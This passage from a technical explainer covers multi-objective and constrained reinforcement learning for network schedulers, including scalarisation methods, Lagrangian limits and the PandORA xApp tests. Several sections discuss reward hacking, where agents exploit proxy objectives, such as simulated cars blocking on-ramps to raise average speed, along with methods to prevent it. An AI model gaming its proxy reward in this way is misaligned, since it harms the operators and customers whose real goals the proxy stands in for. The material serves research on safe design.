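The exchange rate also stays fixed when the network changes. If radio conditions worsen and the link can send only 500 packets a second, an agent with *b* at 10,000 still keeps 100 in reserve. Delay stays at 10 milliseconds, and throughput falls by the full loss of capacity, to 400. That may be what the operator wants. But an engineer who chose *b* under good conditions would have had no reason to notice that, at a capacity of 80 packets a second, the agent can't keep 100 in reserve and the formula gives its highest score to admitting no traffic.

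### The Pareto front and what weighted sums miss

One outcome *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every indicator and better on at least one. The Pareto front from the previous section consists of the outcomes that no available outcome dominates. Writing **V** for the list of an outcome's scores, with higher always better, **V** dominates **V**′ when

$$V_i \ge V'_i \ \text{for every } i \quad \text{and} \quad V_j > V'_j \ \text{for some } j .$$

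On the M/M/1 link, every throughput below 1,000 is on the front, because more throughput always means more delay. The operator can reach any of these points by choosing *b*.

A weighted sum with positive weights always selects something on the front, since a dominating outcome would have scored higher. But some points on the front are out of its reach. Suppose a base station has three settings, each scored from 0 to 100 for throughput and for latency, with 100 the best in both cases:

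| Setting | Throughput score | Latency score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 |
| B | 45 | 45 |
| C | 0 | 100 |

All three are on the Pareto front. If throughput has weight *w* and latency has weight 1 − *w*, then A scores 100*w*, C scores 100(1 − *w*) and B scores 45 whatever the weights. The higher of A's and C's scores is always at least 50, so no choice of weights gives B the highest score.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, state the general result that no linear weighting favours an outcome where the front curves inward. For this base station, the agent picks C at a weight of 0.49 and A at 0.51, and no value in between produces a compromise. If B had scored 55 on both indicators, the agent would have picked it at any *w* between 0.45 and 0.55. Whether a weighted sum can find a compromise depends on the shape of the front, which the operator usually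 doesn't know before training.

### Alternating between extremes

An agent that spends half its time in A and half in C averages 50 on both indicators, which is better than B. Hayes and colleagues report more generally that an agent allowed to mix policies can achieve every trade-off an operator could want using only the policies that weighted sums can find. On this view, it hardly matters that a weighted sum cannot select B.

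The argument assumes that switching has no overhead and that only averages matter. Suppose the base station alternates between A and C every minute. A backup that runs for an hour gets roughly the average throughput. But a control message that arrives during A gets the worst latency on the scale, and a video call has no usable throughput during C.

Hayes and colleagues distinguish two criteria by when the designer applies the operator's utility function *u*, which rates a set of scores. One averages the scores across runs and then computes the utility of those averages, *u*(E[**V**]). The other computes the utility of each run and then averages, E[*u*(**V**)]. In their example, a commuter's employer either tolerates an occasional late arrival or fines every one. Early days can make up for late ones only if the employer is tolerant.

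Let *u* be the lower of the two scores, and treat each minute as a run. Setting B gets 45 whether the designer averages the scores before applying *u* or applies *u* to each minute separately. Alternating between A and C gets 50 the first way and 0 the second. A weighted sum gives the same answer both ways, so it can't penalise bad minutes that average out. Low-latency traffic needs each packet on time, so judging each minute separately is surely closer to what the customer pays for.

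### Chebyshev scalarisation

Scalarisation is the general name for turning several scores into one. Chebyshev scalarisation starts from an ideal point **z**, made up of the best attainable value of each indicator, and looks only at the worst weighted shortfall from it. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) gives the formula

$$g = \max_i \left| w_i \,(f_i - z_i) \right| ,$$

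which the agent minimises. In the three-setting example the ideal point is (100, 100). With both weights at one half, A falls short by 0 on throughput and 100 on latency, so its worst weighted shortfall is 50. C also gets 50. B falls short by 55 on each and gets 27.5, so the agent selects B. It does so for any throughput weight between about 0.36 and 0.64.

This works because the agent can't make up for a bad score on one indicator with a good score on another. However, it can also produce ties between outcomes when one is plainly preferable. At equal weights, (45, 45) and (45, 60) tie at 27.5, even though the second has a better latency score. A designer can break such ties by adding a small weighted sum to the objective.

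Chebyshev scalarisation also leaves open whether the agent should alternate between settings. If the designer applies it to long-run averages, alternating between A and C scores 25 and beats B. The method selects B if the agent has to keep one setting or if the designer scores each period separately.

*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) compares the two formulas mathematically. When policies contain no randomness, Chebyshev scalarisation can find every policy on the Pareto front and linear weighting can't. When policies may mix at random, linear weighting can't single out a particular mixture of A and C. The mixtures lie on a straight line from (100, 0) to (0, 100), and with equal weights they all score 50, so the agent has no reason to prefer one. With any other weights, it chooses A or C alone. Chebyshev weights of 0.7 on throughput and 0.3 on latency select the mixture that averages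 70 for throughput and 30 for latency.

The method needs to know the ideal point. *Multi-condition multi-objective optimization using deep reinforcement learning* (2021) points out that finding it requires optimising each objective separately beforehand. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a set of resource-allocation test problems, instead uses an estimate that changes during training. In its tests, the most reliable formula on fronts that curved strongly inward was a smoothed version of Chebyshev scalarisation, which replaces the abrupt maximum with a gradual one.

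A guarantee about the best policy does not ensure that training will find it. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) tested both formulas on small problems, with 11 sets of weights. Linear weighting missed the inward-curving parts of the front, as the theory predicts. Chebyshev scalarisation found several points there but not the whole front. With both formulas, the agent lost some solutions it had found earlier in training. Pareto Q-learning, which stores sets of trade-offs instead of one score per action, found most of the front.

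One difficulty is that ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards step by step, and a formula based on a minimum or maximum generally can't be broken into steps that add up to the same result. Suppose an agent scores (100, 0) on two indicators in one step and (0, 100) in the next. The lower score in each step is 0, so adding the lower scores gives 0. But each indicator totals 100 over the two steps, so the lower total is 100. If the agent has to learn from one step at a time, its rewards don't show which of these results the designer meant.

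### Keeping the indicators separate

Multi-objective reinforcement learning postpones the choice of weights. After each action, the agent receives a vector, a list with one reward per objective, and it learns a separate long-run value for each:

$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \mathbf{r}_t\right] .$$

Here π is the policy, and the discount factor γ works as before. Two policies can no longer always be ranked, because one may be better on throughput and the other on latency. The designer can therefore train a set of policies that covers the trade-offs the operator might want, and the operator chooses one after seeing how each performs.

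Hayes and colleagues argue that this lets the right people make the decision. An engineer who writes a single formula in advance has to guess both what the decision-makers prefer and how the agent will respond to the weights. They cite work on a wet clutch, a mechanical part that should engage quickly and smoothly. The first study combined speed and smoothness in one reward and got acceptable results. A later study examined several formulas and weightings, and some of the resulting policies were better than the original ones. The engineers in the first study could not have known this from their own results.

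Separate values also help explain decisions. If an operator asks why an agent took six blocks from the low-latency slice, a single-score agent can report only that the alternative scored, for example, 3.4 lower. An agent with separate values can report the expected gain in throughput and the expected increase in delay. The operator can then tell whether the agent predicted the delay badly or gave an accurate prediction too little weight.

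Training a separate policy for every possible set of weights quickly takes a lot of computation. The alternative is to train one policy that takes the weights as an input. *From Intents to Actions* (Demirel, Soldati and Wang, 2026) describes such a controller, developed at Ericsson, for link adaptation, which is the choice of signal format for each transmission. Faster formats carry more bits but fail more often. The controller's reward combines the number of bits delivered with the amount of radio resources used, and a weight ω between 0 and 1 sets the balance between them.

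At each decision, the controller estimates both long-run values for every format and picks the format with the highest weighted sum. Suppose a cautious format has estimated values of 10 for bits and −2 for resources, and an aggressive one has 16 and −6. With ω at 0.5, the aggressive format has the higher sum, 5 against 4. With ω at 0.3, the cautious format does, 1.6 against 0.6. Because the two rewards are recorded separately, the estimates stay useful when the weights change, and one stored experience can train the controller for many values of ω.

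In Demirel and colleagues' simulations, values of ω near 0 produced almost no failed transmissions but low throughput, while with values near 1 about 60 per cent of transmissions failed. Throughput was highest at about 0.34, and spectrum use was most efficient at about 0.5. Putting all the weight on delivered bits doesn't maximise throughput because the reward counts bits per packet, while throughput also depends on how long each packet occupies the radio. An operator therefore can't treat ω as a measure of how much throughput matters to them. Demirel and colleagues use a second agent to adjust ω based on the resulting KPIs. A later section covers how well such controllers perform in tests.

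Because the controller combines its two values with linear weights, it can learn only policies that some weighted sum would select, which excludes a compromise like B.

### The dispute over scalar rewards

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) doubt that reinforcement learning needs separate rewards. They propose that maximising one reward in a rich environment could produce most of the abilities associated with intelligence, including perception and language. A scalar reward (a single number), they argue, can represent weighted combinations of objectives and different attitudes to risk. They regard multi-objective learning as a specialised problem, and expect a method that solves the general problem to solve it too.

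Vamplew and colleagues reply that the scalar is the special case, because it is a vector with one entry. A method for vectors therefore also handles scalars, but the reverse may not hold. They cite the outcomes that no linear weighting selects, as well as *lexicographic* preferences, in which any gain on the more important indicator outweighs every possible gain on the other, and which no single number can represent.

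The mathematical objections are weaker for networks than they look. Weighted sums cannot select setting B, but the Chebyshev score can, and it is also a scalar reward. A designer who already knew that B was best could reward it with 1 and the others with 0. Silver and colleagues likewise observe that a reward designed for the purpose can in principle encode any behaviour. The lexicographic objection is correct for continuous quantities, but network counters often record whole numbers with known limits. If a link never sends more than 1,000 packets a second, a weight of 1,001 on each alarm delivered in that second always puts alarms first. The agent might learn slowly from such a reward, since differences in throughput would be tiny compared with the alarm weight.

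The practical objections are much stronger. Vamplew and colleagues argue that people who specify rewards will not get them right the first time, and that priorities change after deployment. An operator might want low latency during the day and low energy use at night. An agent with separate values for the two can switch immediately, while an agent trained on one fixed combination has to learn again. This argument holds even if a perfect scalar reward exists, because the operator still has to find it.

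The two papers also address partly different questions. Silver and colleagues distinguish their hypothesis, which is about the abilities that emerge when an agent pursues a reward, from the older claim that rewards can express every goal. Their example is an agent rewarded for collecting round pebbles, which might eventually learn to build tools or found a company. Vamplew and colleagues see a danger in the same example, because nothing in the reward limits what the agent does to get more pebbles. A network operator shares this concern, because a very capable agent with a poor proxy objective is worse for the operator than a mediocre agent with the same objective. Even if *Reward is enough* is right about intelligence, it may not help an operator choose a reward for a base station.

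### Indicators with no term

All these methods use only the indicators the designer has included. Suppose setting D scores 60 on both throughput and latency and draws 1 kilowatt, while setting E scores 61 on both and draws 3 kilowatts. If the objective covers only throughput and latency, every weighted sum selects E, and so does Chebyshev scalarisation. An operator choosing among the policies on the Pareto front wouldn't see D either, because E dominates it on the two included indicators. With energy as a third objective, D is also on the front, and some weights select it.

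The same applies to policies that take weights as an input. Demirel and colleagues' controller has no reward for low delay or low energy use, so no value of ω rewards either. The agent that sets ω could monitor the delay and choose the value that keeps it lowest, but it would be choosing among policies trained without regard to delay.

Hayes and colleagues describe how people might discover a missing objective. In their example, an agent controls city traffic, with total pollution as one of its objectives. Someone sees on a map of the results that pollution is high around a school, and splits the pollution objective in two, one for the whole city and one for sensitive places. This fix depends on having the map, and a network operator has no equivalent for a quantity it doesn't measure, such as stalled video.

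## Theory: setting limits on what may get worse

To use a weighted sum, an operator has to decide how many packets per second a millisecond of delay is worth. Setting a maximum acceptable delay is usually easier, and the limit is often already specified in a service-level agreement (SLA), a promised bound on service quality. The agent can then raise throughput as far as the limit allows. This works for any indicator the network records. For quantities nobody records, researchers have proposed keeping the agent close to behaviour the operator already trusts.

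### Constrained Markov decision processes

A constrained Markov decision process is a reinforcement-learning problem with added costs and a limit on each. In state *s*ₜ the agent takes action *a*ₜ and receives a reward *r*, as before, along with costs *c*₁ to *c*ₘ, such as the delay and energy use in that step. The agent looks for the policy π that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_i(\pi) \le d_i , \quad i = 1,\dots,m .$$

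*J*ᵣ is the expected discounted total of the rewards under policy π, and *J*ᵢ is the same total for cost *i*, where the second subscript counts the steps:

$$J_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, c_{i,0} + \gamma\, c_{i,1} + \gamma^2 c_{i,2} + \dots \right] .$$

The limits *d*ᵢ apply to discounted totals here, so a per-step limit has to be converted. With γ at 0.99, a steady delay of 20 milliseconds per step adds up to 2,000 milliseconds, so capping the delay at that level means setting *d* to 2,000. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) uses long-run averages instead, which suit a network that runs continuously.

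Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) argue in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that tuning weights by hand can be as hard as the learning problem itself. Setting a limit avoids this tuning. On the M/M/1 link that can send 1,000 packets a second, limiting the mean delay to 20 milliseconds requires 50 packets a second of spare capacity, so the highest permitted throughput is 950 packets a second.

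### Raising a penalty while its limit is violated

A standard agent still needs one score to maximise. The Lagrangian method gives each cost a weight and lets an algorithm adjust it:

$$L(\pi, b) = J_r(\pi) - \sum_{i=1}^{m} b_i \left( J_i(\pi) - d_i \right), \qquad b_i \ge 0 .$$

*J*ᵣ and *J*ᵢ can be discounted totals, as above, or long-run averages. The weight *b*ᵢ is the Lagrange multiplier. The algorithm picks starting multipliers and trains a policy to maximise *L* while they stay fixed, which is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. It then runs that policy for a while, measures the average cost Ĵᵢ and updates each multiplier:

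$$b_i \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; b_i + \eta\,(\hat{J}_i - d_i)\right) .$$

The multiplier rises when the cost is above its limit and falls when the cost is below it, though never below zero. The step size η sets how fast the multiplier changes. The algorithm then finds the best policy for the new multipliers and repeats.

On the queue, the score is the throughput minus *b* times the excess delay in seconds, and the agent again leaves spare capacity of √*b*. With a starting multiplier of 400 and a step size of 100,000, the rounds go as follows:

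| Round | Multiplier *b* | Throughput (packets/s) | Mean delay (ms) | Change in *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 980 | 50.0 | +3,000 |
| 2 | 3,400 | 942 | 17.1 | −285 |
| 3 | 3,115 | 944 | 17.9 | −208 |
| 4 | 2,907 | 946 | 18.5 | −145 |
| Settled | 2,500 | 950 | 20.0 | 0 |

The final multiplier also helps the operator decide whether to relax the limit. It means that relaxing the limit by a millisecond would gain about 2.5 packets a second, which may be too little to justify the change.

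An operator could skip the updates and apply a fixed penalty to delay beyond 20 milliseconds. On this link, any penalty above 2,500 stops the agent at exactly 950 packets a second, while a penalty of 400 lets it reach 980, where the delay is 50 milliseconds. But nobody knows the 2,500 threshold in advance. An enormous penalty would be safe in theory but could slow learning, like the weight of 1,001 on alarms.

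### The right multiplier and the wrong policy

Paternain and colleagues prove that the best multipliers give the same maximum as the original constrained problem, a property called zero duality gap. Their theorem requires bounded rewards and at least one policy that meets every limit by some margin.

The theorem equates two maximum values but does not guarantee that an agent trained with the best multipliers will respect the limits. In the earlier base station example, setting A scores 100 for throughput and 0 for latency, while C scores the reverse. If the operator wants the highest throughput with an average latency score of at least 50, alternating equally between A and C achieves this. But with a multiplier below 1 on latency, the agent always picks A, and above 1 it always picks C. At exactly 1 the two tie, so the agent may settle on A and break the limit.

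Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by continuing to update the multiplier throughout deployment. They give the agent the current multiplier as an input and train it over a range of multipliers. In the example, each spell of A raises the multiplier until the agent switches to C, which lowers it again. They prove that the long-run averages meet the limits with probability one, again provided that some policy meets them with some margin. The throughput falls short of the best possible by an amount proportional to the step size. The guarantee covers only averages, so it doesn't protect a message that arrives during a spell of A.

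### Average delay and the slowest packets

Suppose the M/M/1 link sends packets in order of arrival. Delays then follow an exponential distribution, and the 99th percentile is about 4.6 times the mean. At 950 packets a second, the mean is exactly 20 milliseconds, but 37 per cent of packets take longer than that and one in a hundred takes longer than 92. Which statistic the limit applies to therefore matters a great deal:

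| The 20 ms limit applies to | Highest throughput (packets/s) | Mean delay (ms) | 99th percentile (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| the mean | 950 | 20.0 | 92 |
| the 99th percentile | 770 | 4.3 | 20 |
| the mean of the slowest 1 per cent | 720 | 3.6 | 16 |

An operator who promises a delay of at most 20 milliseconds for 99 per cent of packets loses almost a fifth of the throughput that the limit on mean delay allowed.

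A limit on a percentile is a chance constraint. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, write it as

$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}\left(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t) \le d\right) \ge 1-\delta ,$$

where δ is the permitted probability of failure. It treats a packet that misses its deadline by a millisecond the same as one that misses by ten seconds. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, also study limits on conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average over the worst cases, which does register how bad they are. The last row of the table is a CVaR limit. Their algorithms handle both kinds of limit, though they guarantee only a locally optimal policy.

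These papers count violations by run, not by packet. If a run lasts an hour and δ is 1 per cent, the agent is allowed to break the limit for 1.7 hours in an average week, and those could well be the busiest hours.

Chance constraints are harder to learn because the agent has to track how much of its budget a run has already used. The costs of single steps do not show whether the run will exceed that budget. Lu and Yi therefore build a table of failure probabilities for each state, remaining budget and time, rounding so that errors fall on the safe side. Certifying a policy close to the limit takes a lot of data, since halving the safety margin roughly quadruples the samples needed for that part of the calculation. Their guarantee also assumes a finite list of states and a simulator that the algorithm can sample at will.

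An easier method replaces the chance constraint with an average one. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assigns a penalty of 1 − δ/(*T*+1) to every unsafe step and −δ/(*T*+1) to every safe one, over *T*+1 steps. If the expected undiscounted total is at most zero, the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ, and so is the probability of having any. The average constraint is stricter than the original. A policy that is unsafe for five steps in one run out of a hundred satisfies a 1 per cent chance constraint, but it averages 0.05 unsafe steps per run, which exceeds the 0.01 that the average constraint allows. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives bounds suggesting that the two problems become equivalent as δ approaches zero.

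### During training and after it

The Lagrangian method raises a penalty only after the agent has broken the limit, as in the first round of the queue example. Its guarantees therefore apply to the finished policy or the long-run average, as do those of the chance and CVaR methods if they learn by trial and error. Breaking limits while learning is acceptable in a simulator, and the rule that Open RAN models must first train offline keeps most early mistakes away from customers. But a policy that meets its limits in simulation can still break them on a real network, so Lu and colleagues call for monitoring of live agents and a way to roll back their changes.

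Setting a stricter limit during learning gives some protection against exceeding the real one. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) tightens each limit by a margin so that the policy meets the real limit despite errors in learning. Aiming for 18 milliseconds instead of 20 would reduce the queue's throughput by about six packets a second. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further and requires every policy that the algorithm runs during training to meet the limit, and proves that this holds with high probability. But the limit is on expected cost, so individual runs can still exceed it.

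An action filter instead checks each proposed action before the base station carries it out and replaces any that would break a rule. The eight users of the low-latency slice generate 41.6 megabits per second, so a filter could reject every allocation to that slice that carries less, from the first training step onwards. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends such filters for conditions that must hold in every state, and constrained Markov decision processes for budgets that apply on average.

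A filter can only be as reliable as its forecast, because an action that breaks no rule now can make a later violation unavoidable. For example, an agent may save energy through cell sleep, which means switching off a carrier or cell at low load. If traffic then surges and the cell takes minutes to restart, it may be too late for any action to prevent a violation. The filter has to reject the earlier decision to switch off, so it needs a model of how traffic will develop. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) requires its condition to hold at every step and uses reachability analysis to work out the states from which the system can still avoid a violation. It assumes that each action has a single predictable outcome, which is not true of mobile traffic.

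Engineers can combine the methods. Chergui and colleagues define planning for a network agent as a choice from a set of safe actions under chance constraints, and they want the agent to test its plan in a simulated copy of the network first. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) trains with a CVaR limit and verifies the finished policy separately. That verification cannot undo a violation that happened during training.

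### Limits that cannot all hold

If radio conditions cut the queue's capacity to 40 packets a second, sending one packet takes 25 milliseconds on average, even with nothing ahead of it, so no throughput meets the 20-millisecond limit. As long as the agent sends the occasional packet, the update rule adds 500 to the multiplier every round. After 200 rounds the multiplier is 102,500. When the link recovers, the agent will hold throughput down to about 680 packets a second until the multiplier has fallen, although 950 would meet the limit.

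Limits can also conflict. Suppose a base station has 50 resource blocks. To meet their SLAs, the broadband slice needs 20, the sensors need 5 and the low-latency slice needs 20. In bad weather the low-latency slice needs 30, which brings the total to 55. The multipliers of the slices that fall short then all keep rising, so which slice loses out depends on step sizes and units of measurement, which are a poor basis for deciding whose traffic suffers.

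Paternain and colleagues give an infeasible problem a value of minus infinity. Lu and Yi's algorithm is more helpful, because it returns "UNRESOLVED" if it can't certify any policy, and a person can then step in. But an xApp that acts several times a second can't wait for a person, so it needs the limits ranked in advance. The agent meets the most important limit first. Among the policies that do so, it chooses those that come closest to meeting the next one, and so on down the list. With low-latency traffic first and the sensors second, broadband gets the remaining 15 blocks. If no policy can meet the first limit, the agent should minimise the violation or hand control back to a fixed scheduling rule.

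### Using up the slack

A limit doesn't reward the agent for doing better than the limit requires. Suppose the queue used to run at 800 packets a second with a mean delay of 5 milliseconds, and the operator sets a limit of 20 milliseconds, believing that no customer would complain about a delay that short. The agent raises throughput to 950 packets a second, and the mean delay rises to 20 milliseconds. This is within the limit, but customers who were used to 5 milliseconds may be dissatisfied.

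Sometimes the operator wants the agent to run close to the limit. Chergui and colleagues describe agents that deliberately use up the slack in an SLA to save energy while staying within strict latency limits. This becomes a problem if the limit was only a rough guess at what customers would tolerate, because the agent makes the worst allowed performance normal.

Averaging over night and day loosens the limit further. If the queue carries 500 packets a second at night, the delay is 2 milliseconds. A limit of 20 milliseconds on the average of the night and day delays then permits 38 milliseconds throughout the day, which allows 974 packets a second. The slowest 1 per cent of daytime packets would take more than 175 milliseconds. An agent that can discard packets could also keep the mean down by dropping those that would arrive late, unless packet loss is limited too.

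Operators can reduce the slack by setting limits for each hour, basing them on current performance instead of the SLA, or keeping a small weight on delay even when it is below the limit. Each option reduces throughput somewhat. For the queue, a limit of 10 milliseconds instead of 20 lowers throughput by 50 packets a second.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Limits protect only the quantities that someone thought to list. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that constraints just move the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying the right constraints. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) tries to learn both the cost function and its limit from people's preferences. This could reveal a missing limit, but only if people can tell from what they see that something is wrong.

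Laidlaw and colleagues start from a policy that already works tolerably, such as an operator's existing scheduler. They assume that under this reference policy the proxy objective has a correlation *r* above zero with the true objective. Reward hacking, in their definition, happens when an agent that optimises the proxy does worse on the true objective than the reference policy did. To prevent it, the agent maximises

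$$J(\pi, \text{proxy}) - \sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}, \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_{s,a}\frac{\mu_{\pi}(s,a)^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)} - 1 .$$

Here μ is the share of time (with later steps counting less) that a policy spends in each state taking each action, and σ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the reference policy. The penalty χ² is zero if the two policies behave identically, and it grows very quickly if the new policy relies on behaviour that is rare under the reference policy.

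Suppose a scheduler has used setting A for 50 per cent of the time, B for 40 per cent and C for 10 per cent. The settings deliver 10, 20 and 21 megabits per second respectively, so the average is 15.1. An agent that maximises throughput always chooses C. With *r* at 0.7 in the formula, always using B scores 15.5 and always using C scores 10.1. The extra megabit from C isn't worth the risk, because the old records contain much less evidence about what else C does.

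The method can protect a quantity that the agent never observes. If customers' videos rarely stalled under the old scheduler, they probably won't stall much more under a policy that behaves similarly. Estimating *r*, though, requires measuring the true objective at least temporarily, perhaps with a few weeks of drive tests under the old scheduler.

In Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulation, self-driving cars that maximised average speed blocked a motorway's on-ramps, which kept the other cars moving fast. The true score, based on total commuting time, fell from −2,280 under the reference policy to −57,380. With the penalty it improved to −1,150, close to the −930 of an agent trained on the true objective. In a pandemic simulation, the best version of the penalty closed only about a fifth of the corresponding gap. These figures are favourable to the penalty because they come from the strength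 that scored best on the true objective, which an operator could not observe.

The penalty counts states as well as actions because penalising unfamiliar actions is not enough by itself. In the glucose simulation, a policy that gave patients slightly less insulin each time looked similar to the reference policy at each step, but it led to dangerous glucose levels. Similarly, a base station could give a slice slightly too few blocks in every interval while the slice's queue grows.

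The guarantee covers only states and actions that occurred under the reference policy, so a scheduler that always made the same choice in a given state leaves the agent almost no room to improve. It also ensures only that the agent will do no worse than the reference policy, not that it will do better.

### Preparing for the worst plausible objective

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, drop the reliance on a single proxy. They consider every possible true objective that has correlation *r* with the proxy under the reference policy, and choose the policy whose worst result is best:

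$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{R \in \mathcal{R}_r} J(\pi, R) .$$

The calculation reduces to another reward with a penalty on χ², but the penalty is smaller if the proxy itself accounts for the change in behaviour. Agents trained with the new method had better worst-case results than those trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method and stayed competitive on the true objective. The better worst-case results are less impressive because the new method directly maximises the worst case.

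The main drawback is that the agent sacrifices performance to guard against some possible objectives that no operator would hold. Liu and colleagues offer a narrower version that considers only weighted sums of known features, but it loses much of its advantage if the true objective depends on other features, as it does when a quantity that matters is unmeasured. The value of *r* is also uncertain. Liu and colleagues chose it by trial and error, and their choices ranged from 0.3 to 0.9 depending on the problem. Both methods also use a neural network to estimate how far the agent has strayed, and Liu and colleagues found that an undertrained network let agents into situations that the reference policy had never visited.

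### Holding everything else steady

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that a simple constraint can prevent the loss of utility caused by an incomplete objective. If the agent keeps every attribute the proxy omits at its starting value, and the proxy values the other attributes as the person does, then any gain on the proxy is a gain for the person. In the earlier example with ten resource blocks, the agent could assign the six idle blocks to broadband but could not touch the two low-latency blocks. The operator's total would rise from 6 to 12 and stay there, instead of then dropping to 10.

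This also prevents good trades. The operator in that example values low-latency blocks twice as highly, so the best total is 20, and an agent that must leave those blocks alone can never reach it. On the M/M/1 link, delay depends only on throughput, so an agent that has to hold the delay constant can't change anything.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recover the lost trades by having a person revise the objective at intervals. Each time, the proxy includes the attributes that currently bring the most and the least utility per unit of the shared budget, and the agent holds all the others fixed. Under their assumptions, this converges to the best possible state. However, the person must know what each attribute is worth at every revision, and the agent must hold steady possibly many attributes that nobody has written down. They concede this will probably remain difficult to do reliably.

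## Experiments that change what a single agent is rewarded for

Testing whether a reward makes an agent neglect something requires changing only the reward. *PandORA* tested 23 xApps, but most differ in what they control, how much weight they give later rewards or how often they act. Only a few of its comparisons isolate the reward, and their results are less clear-cut than the theory predicts.

### One base station and six users

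The tests in *PandORA* ran on Colosseum, a wireless emulator with 128 pairs of servers and software-defined radios. The radios run real cellular software, and a channel emulator alters the signals between them to imitate distance, fading and interference. The test network had one base station with 50 resource blocks and six users, two in each slice, in a layout based on Rome. In the main tests, each broadband user requested a steady 4 megabits per second, each sensor about 45 kilobits and each low-latency user about 89 kilobits. The agents had trained offline on 89 hours of records from networks of up to seven base stations.

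The reward is a weighted sum of three averages: throughput per broadband user, packets sent per sensor, and bytes waiting per low-latency user, which count negatively. The experimenters tried two sets of weights. Multiplying each weight by the largest value on record for its indicator shows how much that indicator could move the score:

| Indicator | Default weight | Alternative weight | Largest recorded value | Largest effect, default | Largest effect, alternative |
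|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadband throughput | 72.04 | 72.04 | 13.88 Mbps | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sensor packets | 0.229 | 1.5 | 304 | 70 | 456 |
| Low-latency buffer | −0.00005 | −0.00005 | 20,186 bytes | −1 | −1 |

The longest low-latency queue on record would lower an agent's reward by one point, which the agent could recover with 14 kilobits per second of extra broadband throughput. The reward nominally includes latency, through the buffer, but latency has almost no effect on it.

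### Different agents with the same weights

The best-known result from these tests is a trade-off between broadband and sensors. These four agents all used the default weights:

| What the agent controls | Discount factor γ | Median broadband throughput (Mbps) | Median sensor packets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slices and schedulers | 0.5 | 4.168 | 16 |
| Slices only | 0.5 | 4.114 | 26 |
| Slices only | 0.99 | 3.636 | 37 |
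| Schedulers only | 0.99 | 2.125 | 25 |

The agent with the highest throughput sent the fewest sensor packets, and the one that sent the most packets had 13 per cent less throughput. The two agents had the same reward weights but different permitted actions and discount factors, so the weight on throughput does not explain the difference between them.

The trade-off among the first three agents exists because the slices share the same 50 blocks. It doesn't extend to the fourth agent. Both agents that control only slices beat the fourth on both indicators, so it is well below the Pareto front.

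The weights do help to explain why the first agent's behaviour scores well. Under the default weights, one more sensor packet is worth 3.2 kilobits per second of broadband throughput. Moving from the first row to the second gains ten packets and gives up 54 kilobits per second, or 5.4 for each packet, so the reward favours the first row. An operator might well prefer the second, with 1.3 per cent less throughput and over 60 per cent more sensor packets. (The comparison is rough because the table gives medians and the reward uses averages.)

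### Changing the weights

*PandORA* then raised the sensor weight from 0.229 to 1.5, which makes a packet worth 21 kilobits per second. For the agent that controls both slices and schedulers, with γ at 0.5, the median rose from 16 packets to 21. Its throughput also rose, from 4.168 to 4.208 megabits per second, although it should have fallen or at best stayed level if the agent had already been on the Pareto front.

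Either the original agent had missed a better policy or the difference is partly luck, since training involves randomness. The published medians summarise repeated experiments, so they can't be used to tell how much two agents trained on identical weights would differ. The retrained agent's score under the new formula, 335, is also about the same as that of the agent in the table's second row, which had trained on the old weights with a narrower choice of actions. Narrowing the choice of actions had therefore achieved about as much as changing the reward.

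In a separate comparison, the experimenters rewarded the share of requested resource blocks that the sensors received, with a weight of 0.5, instead of the number of sensor packets. The permitted actions and discount factor stayed the same. The median rose from 16 packets to 22, and broadband throughput fell, as the theory would predict. A third version rewarded all three slices equally for their share of requested blocks, and it also produced 22 packets and lower throughput.

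The size of the weights can't explain this result. The share of requested blocks never exceeds 1, so the new sensor term could add at most half a point, the same as 7 kilobits per second of broadband. Under the original reward, six more packets would have added 1.4 points, but the agent had not gained them. The result could be chance, or the share may be easier to learn from than a packet count, which also depends on how many packets arrive.

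More frequent reports from the base station raised the sensor packet count more than any of these reward changes. When the base station reported every 250 milliseconds instead of every second, the first agent in the table went from 16 sensor packets to 25, with the default weights and almost the same throughput (4.140 megabits per second).

These results come from one body of experiments. Tsampazi, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) had already tested 12 xApps with the same reward in *A Comparative Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based xApps in O-RAN*. Their headline figures, including those for the alternative weights, match *PandORA*'s to the last digit, so the later paper extends the earlier one and does not independently confirm it. For the same figures, the earlier paper puts the users within 20 metres of the base station, while *PandORA* gives 50 metres.

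Neither paper can show that maximising throughput worsens latency, because the latency term, which had almost no weight in the reward, never conflicted with the other terms. The low-latency slice always had at least 5 of the 50 blocks and carried little traffic, which probably explains why its median buffer reading was zero. The median rose above zero in one later test, with users moving at 3 metres per second, but only to 52 bytes.

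*PandORA* leaves energy out of the agents' inputs, their rewards and the published results, so its comparison of the 23 xApps would not show whether one used much more power than another.

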